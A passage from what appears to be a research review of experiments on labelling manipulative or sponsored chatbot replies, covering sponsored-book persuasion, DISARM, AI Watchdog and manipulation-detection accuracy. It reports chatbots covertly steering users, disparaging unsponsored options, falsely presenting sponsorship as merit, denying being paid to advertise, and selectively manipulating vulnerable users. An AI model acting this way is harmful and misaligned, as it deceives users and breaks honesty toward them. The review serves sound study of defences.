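The figures don't establish whether people noticed the steering and went along with it anyway. The label and warning increased the share of people who noticed bias by 17.6 points. If noticing had made these extra people immune to persuasion, 26.8 per cent of them would have chosen a sponsored book instead of 61.2 per cent. The overall share would then have fallen by 0.176 × 34.4, or about 6 points, which is almost exactly the fall that occurred. The result is therefore compatible with a label that fully protects the people who notice bias because of it, but makes too few people notice. It is also compatible with a label that protects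 nobody. Comparing the choices of people who noticed bias with those of people who didn't would help, although the first group may have been warier to begin with.

### Marking a product and marking an argument

The chatbots' sales techniques suggest why a label on the product might not be enough. Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to check every book description for eleven techniques, and counted a technique only when all three found it. Chatbots with open or unrestricted orders to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all sponsored books and hardly any others. Without a label, they were also 65 percentage points more likely to link sponsored books to the reader's tastes, and wrote 67 more words about them on average.

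The same chatbots undersold the unsponsored books. They added caveats or discouraging remarks to these books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. The researchers' examples include a remark that some readers found a book's pacing slow, and a description that reads only "A collection of cosmic horror short stories".

Underselling the unsponsored books was more closely associated with sponsored choices than praising the sponsored ones was. If a chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one, the reader was 20.9 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than if it had treated them equally. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for appeals to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own techniques. A chatbot might have added more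 caveats about the unsponsored books because the reader had already shown little interest in them. Praise for sponsored books was too common for the study to measure how much it mattered.

A "Sponsored" label marks a product, so a reader can discount the praise beside it. The caveat about slow pacing appears beside a different, unlabelled book and looks like candid criticism. In the savings example, suppose the chatbot added: "Northgate pays 4.3 per cent, but some customers find it slow to release their money." A "Sponsored" label next to Harbour would not mark this sentence, even though the chatbot may have written it because of Harbour's commission.

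Marking the argument would mean attaching a disclosure to the sentence about Northgate. An intent label could disclose that the app earns nothing if the customer chooses Northgate, and a tactic label could disclose that the complaint has no source. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot replies, partly does this with a labelled version in which a bracket beginning with "Sponsored" encloses the whole advertisement. The reader can see where the advertisement starts and stops, but a discouraging remark about a competitor could still fall outside the bracket.

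A chatbot can also start steering a customer before it mentions any product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated a shopping assistant that favours a product through its choice of questions. The savings chatbot might ask whether a customer wants a guaranteed rate, which Harbour offers, but not whether they might need the money early. The customer answers truthfully, and the recommendation of Harbour follows logically from the answers. No sentence is misleading, so there is none to mark, but a notice covering the whole conversation could warn the customer that the questions also serve Harbour's interests.

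Salvi and colleagues didn't test labels on caveats, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Their warning also covered the chatbot's promotion in general, and it still didn't help much. Other features of the experiment may have limited the effect of any label. Participants were told not to look up the books elsewhere, which ruled out getting a second opinion, the most obvious response to a conflict of interest. They also had to choose a book even if they distrusted the chatbot, whereas someone who distrusts a political chatbot can keep the opinion they already had. The chatbot had also written the shop's book descriptions.

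Buyers also had little reason to avoid sponsored books, which were no worse than the rest. Real sponsored products may be worse than the alternatives. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle conflicts between users' interests and those of the companies deploying them. In one test, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83 per cent of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. A label might have more effect here because it would give buyers a reason to compare prices.

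### Sponsorship as a selling point

The label hardly changed the chatbots' behaviour, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as evidence that a book was good or especially suitable. The researchers illustrate this with the sentence "This book is sponsored because of its outstanding reception." Any such claim was false, because the software had picked the sponsored books at random.

A label that says only "Sponsored" allows this kind of explanation, because a user might think the shop chose the product on merit. "The publisher paid us to recommend this book" would be harder to present as praise for the book. A labelling rule could also forbid chatbots from citing sponsorship as a reason to buy.

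There was no sign that the label made the chatbots exaggerate more in general, although human advisers did so after disclosing a conflict of interest. But the researchers had fixed the labelled chatbot's prompt in advance, so the experiment couldn't show how a retailer would adapt to the label.

### What buyers did after the debriefing

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, because participants who had been persuaded were as likely to keep their books as those who had chosen without persuasion. But nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. Many may not have cared much which book they chose, in which case they had little reason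 to resist the chatbot.

The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a chatbot that tried to persuade people, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only put sponsored books first, and by an insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page.

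The fall was about as large in the labelled group (5.0 points) as in the unlabelled one (5.2), even though the labelled group already knew that the chatbot promoted certain books. Salvi and colleagues infer that the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, was more informative than the label. It may also have been more upsetting. Some users of the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, without arguing for them, still changed their minds, which suggests that they objected to hidden promotion by a chatbot even without sales talk.

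Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the debriefing. This doesn't show that the persuasion had served them well, because their only alternative was a dollar. Offering them the other four books again, with neutral descriptions, would have better tested whether they regretted their choice.

### A "Sponsored" link below the reply

In an earlier experiment, reported in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a less prominent label on a general-purpose chatbot. They told the 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality and had them use it for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some used a chatbot without advertisements. Others used one that inferred their interests from the conversation and worked relevant products into its replies, nearly eight times per conversation on average. For about half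 of this second group, a small blue "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of each reply that contained an advertisement. Clicking it opened a window that listed the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them.

About half of the 58 people with the link noticed it. Tang's *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation of the work, puts the figure at 51.7 per cent and reports that only two people clicked. More participants noticed the products or brands (67 to 88 per cent of those who received advertisements, depending on the group), but many thought the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular or relevant. Some mistook links to advertisers' websites for references, which made the replies seem better sourced.

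This may be why participants rated GPT-4o's replies as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none. Replies with labelled advertisements scored lower than those with unlabelled ones on every quality rated, but still scored higher on credibility and helpfulness than replies without advertisements. Each combination of model and label had only about 30 participants, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The experiment also didn't measure purchases, so it can't show whether the lower ratings would have protected anyone.

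Participants became more critical once asked about advertising. Twenty-six called manipulation a drawback of chatbot advertising, and 22 said that advertisements or product placement had reduced their trust. Some of this criticism was of chatbot advertising in general, since people who had seen no advertisements also answered the questions.

People were more likely to complain to the chatbot than to click the link. About 18 asked it about the advertising, often telling it to stop ("remove the portion about nike, please"). GPT-4o usually followed these requests over its advertising instructions, while the older GPT-3.5 had trouble complying. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no. Tang and colleagues recommend letting users control advertisements, and ask why they are seeing them, through the conversation. This would suit the way people use chatbots,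 but it would work only if the chatbot answered honestly.

They also suggest highlighting the parts of a reply that sponsorship has influenced. In one case, the chatbot drafted a teacher's cover letter and added a sentence about using Canva, a design service, to make classroom materials. The teacher hadn't asked for this and considered it inappropriate. A "Sponsored" link in the corner doesn't show which sentence is the advertisement, and an applicant who missed that sentence could send an employer an invented detail about their work.

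Chatbot services can also keep advertising out of the reply. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. OpenAI says that these advertisements will not alter the chatbot's answers, according to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026). A conventional label suits separate advertisements better, because all the paid material is in one place. The closest equivalent in Salvi and colleagues' experiment is the chatbot that put sponsored books first without arguing for them, which had only a small influence on choices.

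### Comparison tables and shopping agents

Users may be able to counter a biased recommendation by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that a user could add when a chatbot was told to favour sponsored products. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by an average factor of about 47 in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table gives every product the same columns, which probably leaves less room to describe one more warmly than another. The test involved no shoppers, and it doesn't show how many people would think to make such a request. A label could prompt them with a line such as "Ask for a table comparing all the options."

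Some buyers may never see a label because they have left the choice to an AI agent. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested whether promotional wording influences models when they choose between software tools. The experiment included three forms of disclosure, one of which added "[SPONSORED]" to the promotional description. Together, they reduced the models' preference for such descriptions but didn't remove it. Another form, a warning in the system prompt, made no detectable difference for four of the five models, though 120 to 150 trials per comparison may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

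## Experiments marking individual replies as manipulative

Two experiments from 2026 labelled the tactics in individual chatbot replies during live conversations. In one, labels naming the chatbot's tactics and hidden motives cut its influence on people's beliefs by 78 per cent. In the other, a dismissible alert made users less likely to follow the chatbot's steering, although most never flagged a manipulative reply.

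### What a DISARM user sees

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested DISARM, an interface that adds labels to a chatbot conversation. The chat window looks ordinary until the chatbot's third reply, when a notice appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifies the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. Tags also appear beneath any earlier replies that used a tactic, so the user learns that the manipulation began while the conversation still felt normal. The interface then shows a short tutorial.

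From then on, a small tag beneath each manipulative reply names the type of pressure. If the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the phrase containing the tactic, names the tactic, explains in a sentence how it might affect the reader and describes the hidden motive it may serve. In the savings example, it could highlight "our experts rate it the safest choice", call this an appeal to authority and add that the chatbot may be serving the seller's interests. DISARM also dims replies that don't use the same kind of pressure, so the user can scroll back and see how often that kind has come up.

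A small button in the corner opens a running summary. The button grows and wiggles when DISARM marks a new reply. The summary, laid out like a nutrition label, gives the share of replies that used a tactic, lists the tactics and motives so far, and describes what a healthier assistant would have done. The full summary appears again when the conversation ends.

The researchers chose this design after interviewing 12 people who had tried a prototype. People found the prototype's large side panel, which listed every tactic, overwhelming and rarely used it. They paid most attention to the tags, which took no effort to read. One person had sensed that the chatbot was pushing them but couldn't tell how until the tags appeared. The prototype's chatbot was often so blatant that people saw little point in reading the labels, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

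### Labels taken from the chatbot's own plan

DISARM took its labels from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, so it didn't have to work out which replies were manipulative. Each plan included at most one of 17 tactics and one of five hidden motives. The researchers had also built the chatbot, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and instructed it to steer people towards a harmful goal without revealing that it had one. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

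The experiment assumed that the labels were correct. A company trying to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to share its chatbot's plans, and an AI classifier the researchers tried did badly at identifying tactics from the text alone. Even labels based on the plan could sometimes be wrong, since a model might plan to flatter someone and then write a reply without flattery. However, none of the people interviewed rejected a label outright.

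### The effect on beliefs

The 488 American participants rated eight statements from 0 to 100 for how true they thought each one was. The statements included "Overworking can lead to better outcomes" and "Companies generally act in users' best interests". Each person then chose one to discuss from the statements they had rated least true and felt least sure about. They sent the chatbot seven to ten messages while it tried to make the statement seem truer. During the chat, 238 participants had DISARM and 250 had a plain chat window. Everyone rated the statement again straight afterwards.

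Belief in the statement rose by an average of 15.30 points without labels and 3.30 points with them, a 78 per cent reduction. The labels reduced the shift by 12.10 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.91 to 16.28), or about half a standard deviation, after adjusting for differences between topics. The percentage reduction is less certain. Given the spread of people's answers, it could plausibly be anything from about 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The effect didn't vary significantly between topics, although some topics had few participants.

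The true percentage could be higher than 78. People discussed statements they had rated low, so some of the shift may be the same drift towards moderate answers that could have affected Orchinik and Rand's results. If drift added 3 points in both groups, the labels prevented almost all of the persuasion.

Two other features of the experiment may have made the labels look more effective than they would be elsewhere. The chatbot had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so users who objected after reading a tag may have faced less pressure. A more persistent chatbot might have persuaded some of them. DISARM users also saw the full summary of the chatbot's tactics shortly before they rated the statement again, and some may have stuck to their original answer to avoid looking gullible.

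The experiment can't show which part of DISARM produced the effect. DISARM opens with a general warning and combines a tactic label, which names techniques, with an intent label, which names motives. The warning could explain much of the effect, since Orchinik and Rand's short warning about AI persuasion roughly halved attitude change without marking any replies. The disclosed motives could also explain much of it, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent label had a similar effect. Naming the tactics may have added a great deal or nothing. The researchers recommend testing the parts separately.

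### Opinions of the chatbot

People who saw the labels rated the chatbot and its advice worse on all ten measures. The table gives average ratings for seven of them, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Without labels | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The chatbot was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The chatbot was reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| The chatbot was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
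| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| They planned to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The labels lowered people's opinions of the chatbot's ethics more than their opinions of its ability, which is a sensible response to a chatbot that manipulates people skilfully. Their intention to act on its advice fell by about a point, so some people still planned to follow the advice even though they had come to distrust the chatbot.

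The researchers then told everyone that the chatbot had deliberately used manipulative tactics, and revealed its hidden aim. Among people who had seen no labels, the average intention to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63, still higher than the 3.23 that DISARM users had given before the explanation. Labels during the conversation may therefore protect people better than an explanation afterwards. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because people may have wanted their second answer to be consistent with the one they had given a few minutes earlier.

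The labels may also make users trust honest chatbots less. Before the conversation, both groups averaged about 4.6 when asked whether AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind. By the end of the study, the average had fallen to 4.18 among DISARM users and 4.54 among the others, even though everyone knew by then that the chatbot had manipulated them. Three other measures of trust in AI assistants fell by similar amounts in both groups.

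### How users pushed back

The researchers sorted the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent into 16 kinds of response, some of which could overlap. In 40.5 per cent of messages, users simply carried on with the conversation. In 28.4 per cent, they argued with the chatbot, for instance by questioning its logic, describing their own circumstances or asking for citations. They tried to redirect it in 24.0 per cent ("could you stop pushing the paid apps") and expressed disbelief, unease or anger in 7.0 per cent. They challenged its motives in only 4.6 per cent, as in "I need objective advice, not flattery".

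These figures probably understate how much people resisted once they had seen the labels. The notice appeared after the third reply and conversations averaged about eight messages, so people must have sent roughly a third of the messages before it. But some of the messages counted as redirection look like ordinary questions. About half of that category were requests for more specific advice, such as the names of stocks. The researchers also didn't classify the messages of people who saw no labels, so it isn't clear how much of the pushback the labels caused.

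DISARM users who more often went along with the chatbot tended to shift further towards its position (a correlation of 0.28). Those who more often expressed doubt or emotion shifted less (−0.22), as did those who more often argued with the content, though more weakly (−0.13). Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably correlated with the direction of the shift. These correlations don't show that pushing back protects people, because those who are hard to persuade may argue more.

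The researchers suggest that an interface could help users ask for evidence or another point of view, since many users don't act on a warning without help. They also worry that such help could make it seem safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when the best response would be to leave. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether labels would have prompted them to stop.

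### Alerts from a cartoon dog

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested labels from an independent monitor, which had to judge replies from the text alone. Their 150 American participants used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. The researchers instructed the chatbot to include a "dark pattern", a technique that steers people against their own interests, in ten of its 28 replies. The techniques were paying empty compliments, favouring one brand, claiming human memories or feelings, slipping in topics nobody had raised, and suggesting something harmful.

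After each of these replies, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's steering. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel as "a boutique gem" and described its rival in one plain sentence, although the rival was cheaper and had better Google ratings. Participants could follow a link to check this. They could also click a flag beside any reply they thought contained a dark pattern.

The monitoring software appeared beside the chat as a cartoon dog that barked when it detected a dark pattern. The alert named the suspected type and included a question meant to make the user reconsider the reply, but it did not state that the reply was manipulative. Some participants could dismiss the alert, while others had to write a response before continuing. Two more groups had no alerts but read a briefing on the five dark patterns beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example. Each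 group had 30 people.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert requiring a written response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert made a statistically significant difference to how often people followed the steering, lowering the rate by 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Half of the people with no help (about 15) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent (about 4) of those with the dismissible alert.

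Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the alert with a written response to work best. In earlier studies of single decisions, people relied less on AI when they had to stop and think before accepting its recommendation. The researchers suggest that writing a response may have taken up attention people needed for judging the chatbot's reply, but they didn't measure attention. The difference between the two alerts wasn't statistically significant, and the effects of the briefings narrowly missed significance. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the dismissible alert changed people's choices, but weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

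A lower acceptance rate isn't always an improvement, because some of the chatbot's suggestions may have been good ones. Participants accepted 77 per cent of the suggestions that came with an empty compliment, and many might have accepted the same suggestions without it. No group used a chatbot free of dark patterns, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the manipulation from the appeal of the suggestion. The hotel choice is better evidence that the alert helped people, because the option the chatbot favoured was worse on both price and ratings.

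Participants left 54 of the 300 choices at the end of the two tasks blank, and the researchers counted these as refusals to follow the chatbot. If people who were tired of alerts skipped more choices, the alerts would look more effective than they were. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for the hotel or stay in it.

### Resisting without noticing

Eighty per cent of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies, and people with the dismissible alert flagged hardly more than those with no help. Afterwards, they rated the presence of dark patterns at an average of 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.51 among people with no help. Even allowing for the uncertainty from small groups, the alert could have raised this average by about a third of a point at most. The alert seems to have made people resist the chatbot without making them more aware of being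 manipulated.

Clicking a flag is an imperfect measure of recognition. Someone who has just seen the dog bark at a reply may see no point in flagging it, and people who had no briefing may not have known what to look for. The answers to the final question are harder to dismiss because they didn't depend on anyone choosing to click. People may have taken the alert as a cue to look again, perhaps by checking the hotel's rating, without deciding that the chatbot was manipulating them. If so, the alert would help while it was on the screen but might not teach people to spot the same tactic later.

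Other results from the experiment suggest that noticing manipulation and resisting it are separate. Participants flagged false claims to human experience more than any other dark pattern (14 per cent), yet followed the steering in 73.3 per cent of those cases. People who did better on a test of telling real news from fake flagged slightly more manipulative replies but followed the steering about as often as everyone else. These comparisons were exploratory. The chatbot's suggestions also differed from one dark pattern to another, so some may simply have been more appealing.

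Other research also suggests that people can recognise influence without resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Werner and colleagues in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. They also cite five studies by Pennycook and colleagues, with 7,286 participants, on training people to spot emotional manipulation. Participants got better at spotting it, but they got better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

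Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested a stronger warning on their flattering chatbot. Their first banner said the chatbot might agree with users who were wrong, and the stronger one added that this behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The stronger banner made people trust the chatbot less and rate its replies as less objective and lower in quality. It did not significantly change how right people thought they had been in a quarrel (a reduction of 0.09 standard deviations) or their willingness to make amends (0.01). The researchers cite Chan and Sengupta's earlier finding that flattery can influence people who know it is insincere.

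DISARM may have succeeded where these banners failed because it was more specific. A warning is harder to dismiss as meant for other people when the interface highlights the flattering phrase and suggests a motive. The experiments also measured different things, and people may have more reason to hold on to a flattering view of their own behaviour than to a new opinion about whether companies look after their users. Deciding between these explanations would require testing DISARM's labels on the same kind of personal conflict.

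A study that only asked people what they had noticed would have made the dog's alert look useless, although it changed people's choices.

The dog's success also raises an ethical problem because, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out, a monitor that changes people's choices while they read is also persuading them. A shop that controlled the dog could have it bark at recommendations for rival products. They argue that independent auditors should check the monitor as well as the chatbot. They also want the monitor to run on the user's own device, because it has to read every message and could otherwise help a company identify which users are easiest to influence.

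### Labels on social media posts

Researchers have also tested manipulation labels on social media posts. In *Flagging Emotional Manipulation*, Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama (2025) surveyed 945 Americans about true and false health posts with warning labels for manipulative content. They measured participants' opinions of the posts and willingness to share them, and found that reactions differed between types of label. They argue for such labels partly because software can identify emotionally manipulative language but can't yet detect misinformation fully automatically.

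Including true posts matters because a label can correctly identify a tactic and still put someone off good advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites the survey as part of the evidence that disclosure alone doesn't reliably protect people from biased influence. That evidence is one reason DISARM explains its tags.

Jose, Geeng and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Label?*, showed 1,187 people posts that used propaganda techniques, such as faulty reasoning or emotional appeals in place of logical ones. People were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share a post when it was labelled as using these techniques. Their willingness to share also depended on their political affiliation.

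These results may not apply to chatbots. Sharing is public, so embarrassment may stop people from passing on a labelled post even if they believe it. Advice from a chatbot is usually private, and the user only has to decide whether to follow it. Unlike a post, a chatbot can also respond to a user's doubts. One DISARM user asked about manipulation, received reassurance from the chatbot and replied, "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you." A more trusting user might have accepted the reassurance and ignored the next tag.

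### Untested cases

Neither chatbot experiment tested what happens when labels appear on an honest chatbot. AI Watchdog's alerts included some false alarms. People in the dismissible-alert group received about 13 alerts on average, about four of them on replies that the researchers hadn't scripted to be manipulative. But the main measure counted only the choices people made after scripted manipulation, so it can't show whether false alarms discouraged anyone from taking a good suggestion.

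Research on news suggests that users might trust labels on chatbot replies even when the labels are wrong. Horne and Nevo's *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 participants, who relied on headline warnings when deciding what to trust, even when the warnings were mistaken. Horne and Nevo attribute this to a habit people have formed because most of the labels they have seen were correct. Users who came to trust a chatbot monitor in the same way could reject sound medical advice because it was wrongly tagged as manipulative.

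Whether labelling a suspicious reply is better than blocking it or leaving it alone depends partly on how much such mistakes reduce the value of good replies. The earlier calculation assumed that labels prevent half of the harm from manipulative replies and remove a fifth of the value of good ones. If labels instead prevent 78 per cent of the harm, in line with the belief shift in the DISARM experiment, and still remove a fifth of the value of good replies, labelling is the best choice when the chance that a reply is manipulative is between about 20 and 78 per cent. But if they also remove 78 per cent of the value of good replies, labelling is never better than both alternatives. Testing DISARM's labels on an honest chatbot's replies could show which figure for the lost value is closer to the truth.

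The effect of long-term use is also unknown, because each experiment took place in a single session of 40 minutes or less. Over several months, users might learn to recognise tactics without help, or they might stop noticing the tags. A longer trial is feasible, since Velez and colleagues studied people using a specially built chatbot for about three months. Labels on that chatbot's rare political arguments might stay noticeable for longer than DISARM's frequent tags, but users would get less practice at understanding them.

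Nobody has tested labelling individual replies with only a tag, such as "flattery" or "social pressure". This would be the easiest kind of label for a company to add to a chatbot. DISARM's tags came with a notice, a tutorial and explanations, and AI Watchdog's alerts came with a question. The DISARM researchers recorded how participants used the labels, so they could check whether people who never opened an explanation were also less persuaded, although those people might differ from the rest in other ways. The closest test was of Ibrahim and colleagues' unsuccessful banner, a fixed warning about flattery with no examples from the conversation.

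## Tests of whether manipulative replies can be identified accurately

DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plans. A monitor in everyday use wouldn't have those plans and would have to infer each tactic from the conversation. People who try this agree only moderately about which replies are manipulative, and software has done best on obvious or heavily scripted examples. If manipulative replies are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will raise many false alarms.

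### What each labeller knows

The company behind the savings chatbot knows about the Harbour commission, but it may not know everything its chatbot does. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) points out that training a model on people's approval can make it flatter users or defend false claims too persuasively, without anyone planning it. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was so agreeable it endorsed clearly harmful ideas. A company that built its chatbot on such a model would not find the problem in its own system prompt.

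Testing a chatbot with a few questions might not reveal manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues describe research in which a model answered most people properly but subtly steered those who seemed vulnerable. In their own tests of public models, the same prompt produced a manipulative reply on some runs but not others.

A model's account of its own aims isn't always true. For example, Tang and colleagues' advertising chatbot denied that it was being paid to advertise. Even if a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, a habit acquired in training might not appear in that reasoning.

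An outside monitor sees only the text, so it can't tell whether the experts in the Harbour reply exist. Researchers who test commercial chatbots have a similar problem. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative replies, but it couldn't systematically test the effect of companies' private system prompts.

### What intent can mean for a model

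A statement that a chatbot "intends" to manipulate someone could refer to its deployer's purpose, a plan the model wrote, or a pattern in its behaviour. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation differ in how they treat incentives, intent, harm and covertness. They are particularly concerned with manipulation that a system's designers never intended. A chatbot trained on users' ratings has an incentive to flatter them if flattery raises the ratings, even if its developers would prefer honest answers.

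"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" defines a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", the definition can be applied to a language model's behaviour without settling whether the model really has intentions.

An auditor could apply this idea to the savings chatbot by moving the commission from Harbour to its rival Northgate and changing nothing else. If the chatbot began praising Northgate and finding fault with Harbour, it would be acting as if it were pursuing the commission, whatever reasons it gave. The test requires control of the system prompt and many repeated conversations, so a monitor that reads only one customer's chat can't run it.

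A definition of manipulation that requires a deliberate purpose excludes unplanned flattery, while one that ignores purpose may include honest mistakes, such as quoting last month's interest rate. Labels that name a tactic can partly avoid this problem, because a phrase like "most savers like you" puts the same pressure on the reader whether or not anyone intended it. DISARM's labels also named a motive, which is rarely clear from a reply's wording.

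### How far people agree

Two people who label replies will sometimes give the same answer by chance, so the percentage on which they agree can be misleading. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

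In the AI Watchdog experiment, two of the researchers separately read 150 of the chatbot's replies without knowing which ones were scripted to be manipulative. They agreed on 90.7 per cent of the replies. Each found a manipulative technique in 47, or about 31 per cent. By chance, both would have found a technique in about 10 per cent of the replies and none in about 47 per cent, for a total agreement of 57 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore (0.907 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or 0.78.

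People can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers looked for manipulative patterns in 24 texts written by language models. They marked sycophancy in most of the texts, yet their agreement on it, measured with a version of kappa for three people, was only 0.111. If two people each say yes to 90 per cent of cases, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so actual agreement of 84 per cent would give a kappa of 0.11.

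The DISARM researchers also tried labelling replies from the text alone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that two of them annotated 100 replies, with kappas from 0.352 to 0.486. AI Watchdog's kappa was higher, at 0.78, probably in part because its script made the manipulation easy to spot. For the choice of hotel, its chatbot was told to describe the favoured hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in "exactly one plain sentence". For another technique, it had to claim a personal memory outright. DISARM's chatbot could choose among 17 tactics or use none, and was told to hide its agenda.

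Some techniques were hard to identify even in AI Watchdog's scripted conversations. Both researchers recognised all 12 replies that suggested something harmful. Of the eight replies that introduced a topic the user hadn't raised, one researcher correctly identified five and the other seven. Changing the subject is normal in conversation, so whether a new topic counts as manipulative depends on what the user would have welcomed.

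For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write whole conversations between a chatbot and a user. They told the models to make the chatbot use one of seven manipulative tactics, or simply to make it persuasive or helpful. Three people read each of 100 conversations. Their agreement on whether the chatbot was manipulative at all was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. For individual tactics, alpha ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure to 0.17 for "negging", or making people feel bad about themselves so that they comply. Alpha tends to be lower for rare tactics, and a measure less sensitive to rarity put agreement on negging at 0.50. Even so, people are more likely to dispute a label that names a tactic than one that only calls the chatbot manipulative.

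Annotators found manipulation in 84 per cent of the conversations in which the chatbot was told to manipulate, and in 75 per cent of those in which it was told only to persuade. A deployer could therefore truthfully report that it had told its chatbot to persuade, even though the chatbot was using guilt and fear.

Scoring how manipulative a conversation is is also difficult. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only six. Their alpha, a measure of agreement, was still 0.61, which suggests that many of the differences were small.

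Agreement between labellers can improve with practice. In *SafePersuasion*, Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025) sorted Reddit comments written by people into rational persuasion and manipulation. Two of the researchers labelled six batches of 50 comments and discussed their disagreements for one to three hours after each batch. By the last two batches, their kappa was between 0.69 and 0.71.

This shows that two people can learn to apply the same definition, but users may not share it. Kong and colleagues classify appeals to authority as manipulation. On a strict reading, that puts a comment citing the World Health Organization on vaccines in the same category as the Harbour reply's appeal to unnamed experts. A detector that copied these labels perfectly could still annoy users who wanted to know what experts think.

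### Scores for detection software

The DISARM researchers tested a language model on the 100 replies they had annotated. Its agreement with the human annotators was hardly better than chance (kappa between 0.010 and 0.106), and the researchers gave up on the approach.

AI Watchdog's classifier did much better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared nine models on 90 scripted replies each and chose Llama 3.3 70B, which was 92 per cent accurate. It caught 28 of the 30 manipulative replies (93 per cent recall) and wrongly flagged five of the 60 harmless ones, so 28 of its 33 flags were correct (85 per cent precision). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 89 per cent. Two of the rejected models caught every manipulative reply but also flagged about half or more of the harmless ones, and a third flagged 54 harmless replies.

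These scores make the classifier look better than it is, because the researchers used the same 90 replies to choose it. They had also told it to look for "multiple sentences for one option, one sentence for the other", which closely matched their instructions to the chatbot. Someone monitoring a real shop's chatbot wouldn't know its instructions in advance.

When participants used the chatbot, the classifier flagged 25 per cent of the supposedly harmless replies (about 4.4 of the 18 in each person's conversations), compared with 8 per cent in the selection test. Most of these flags were probably mistakes, since the researchers who checked the replies found a technique in only 2 per cent of the supposedly harmless ones. The classifier also missed about 13 per cent of the scripted manipulative replies. Some of the missed replies may have contained nothing to detect, since each researcher found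 no technique in 12 per cent of the scripted manipulative replies.

A detector can also score well because most of the conversations it is tested on are manipulative. In Contro and colleagues' study, annotators judged roughly two-thirds of the conversations manipulative, so a program that flagged every conversation would have had an F1 score of about 0.80. A small model trained on the data did barely better, at 0.81. The best detector, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.91 for manipulation in general but averaged 0.62 across all the categories. It caught 91 per cent of the conversations that used fear, though fewer than half of its flags for fear were correct.

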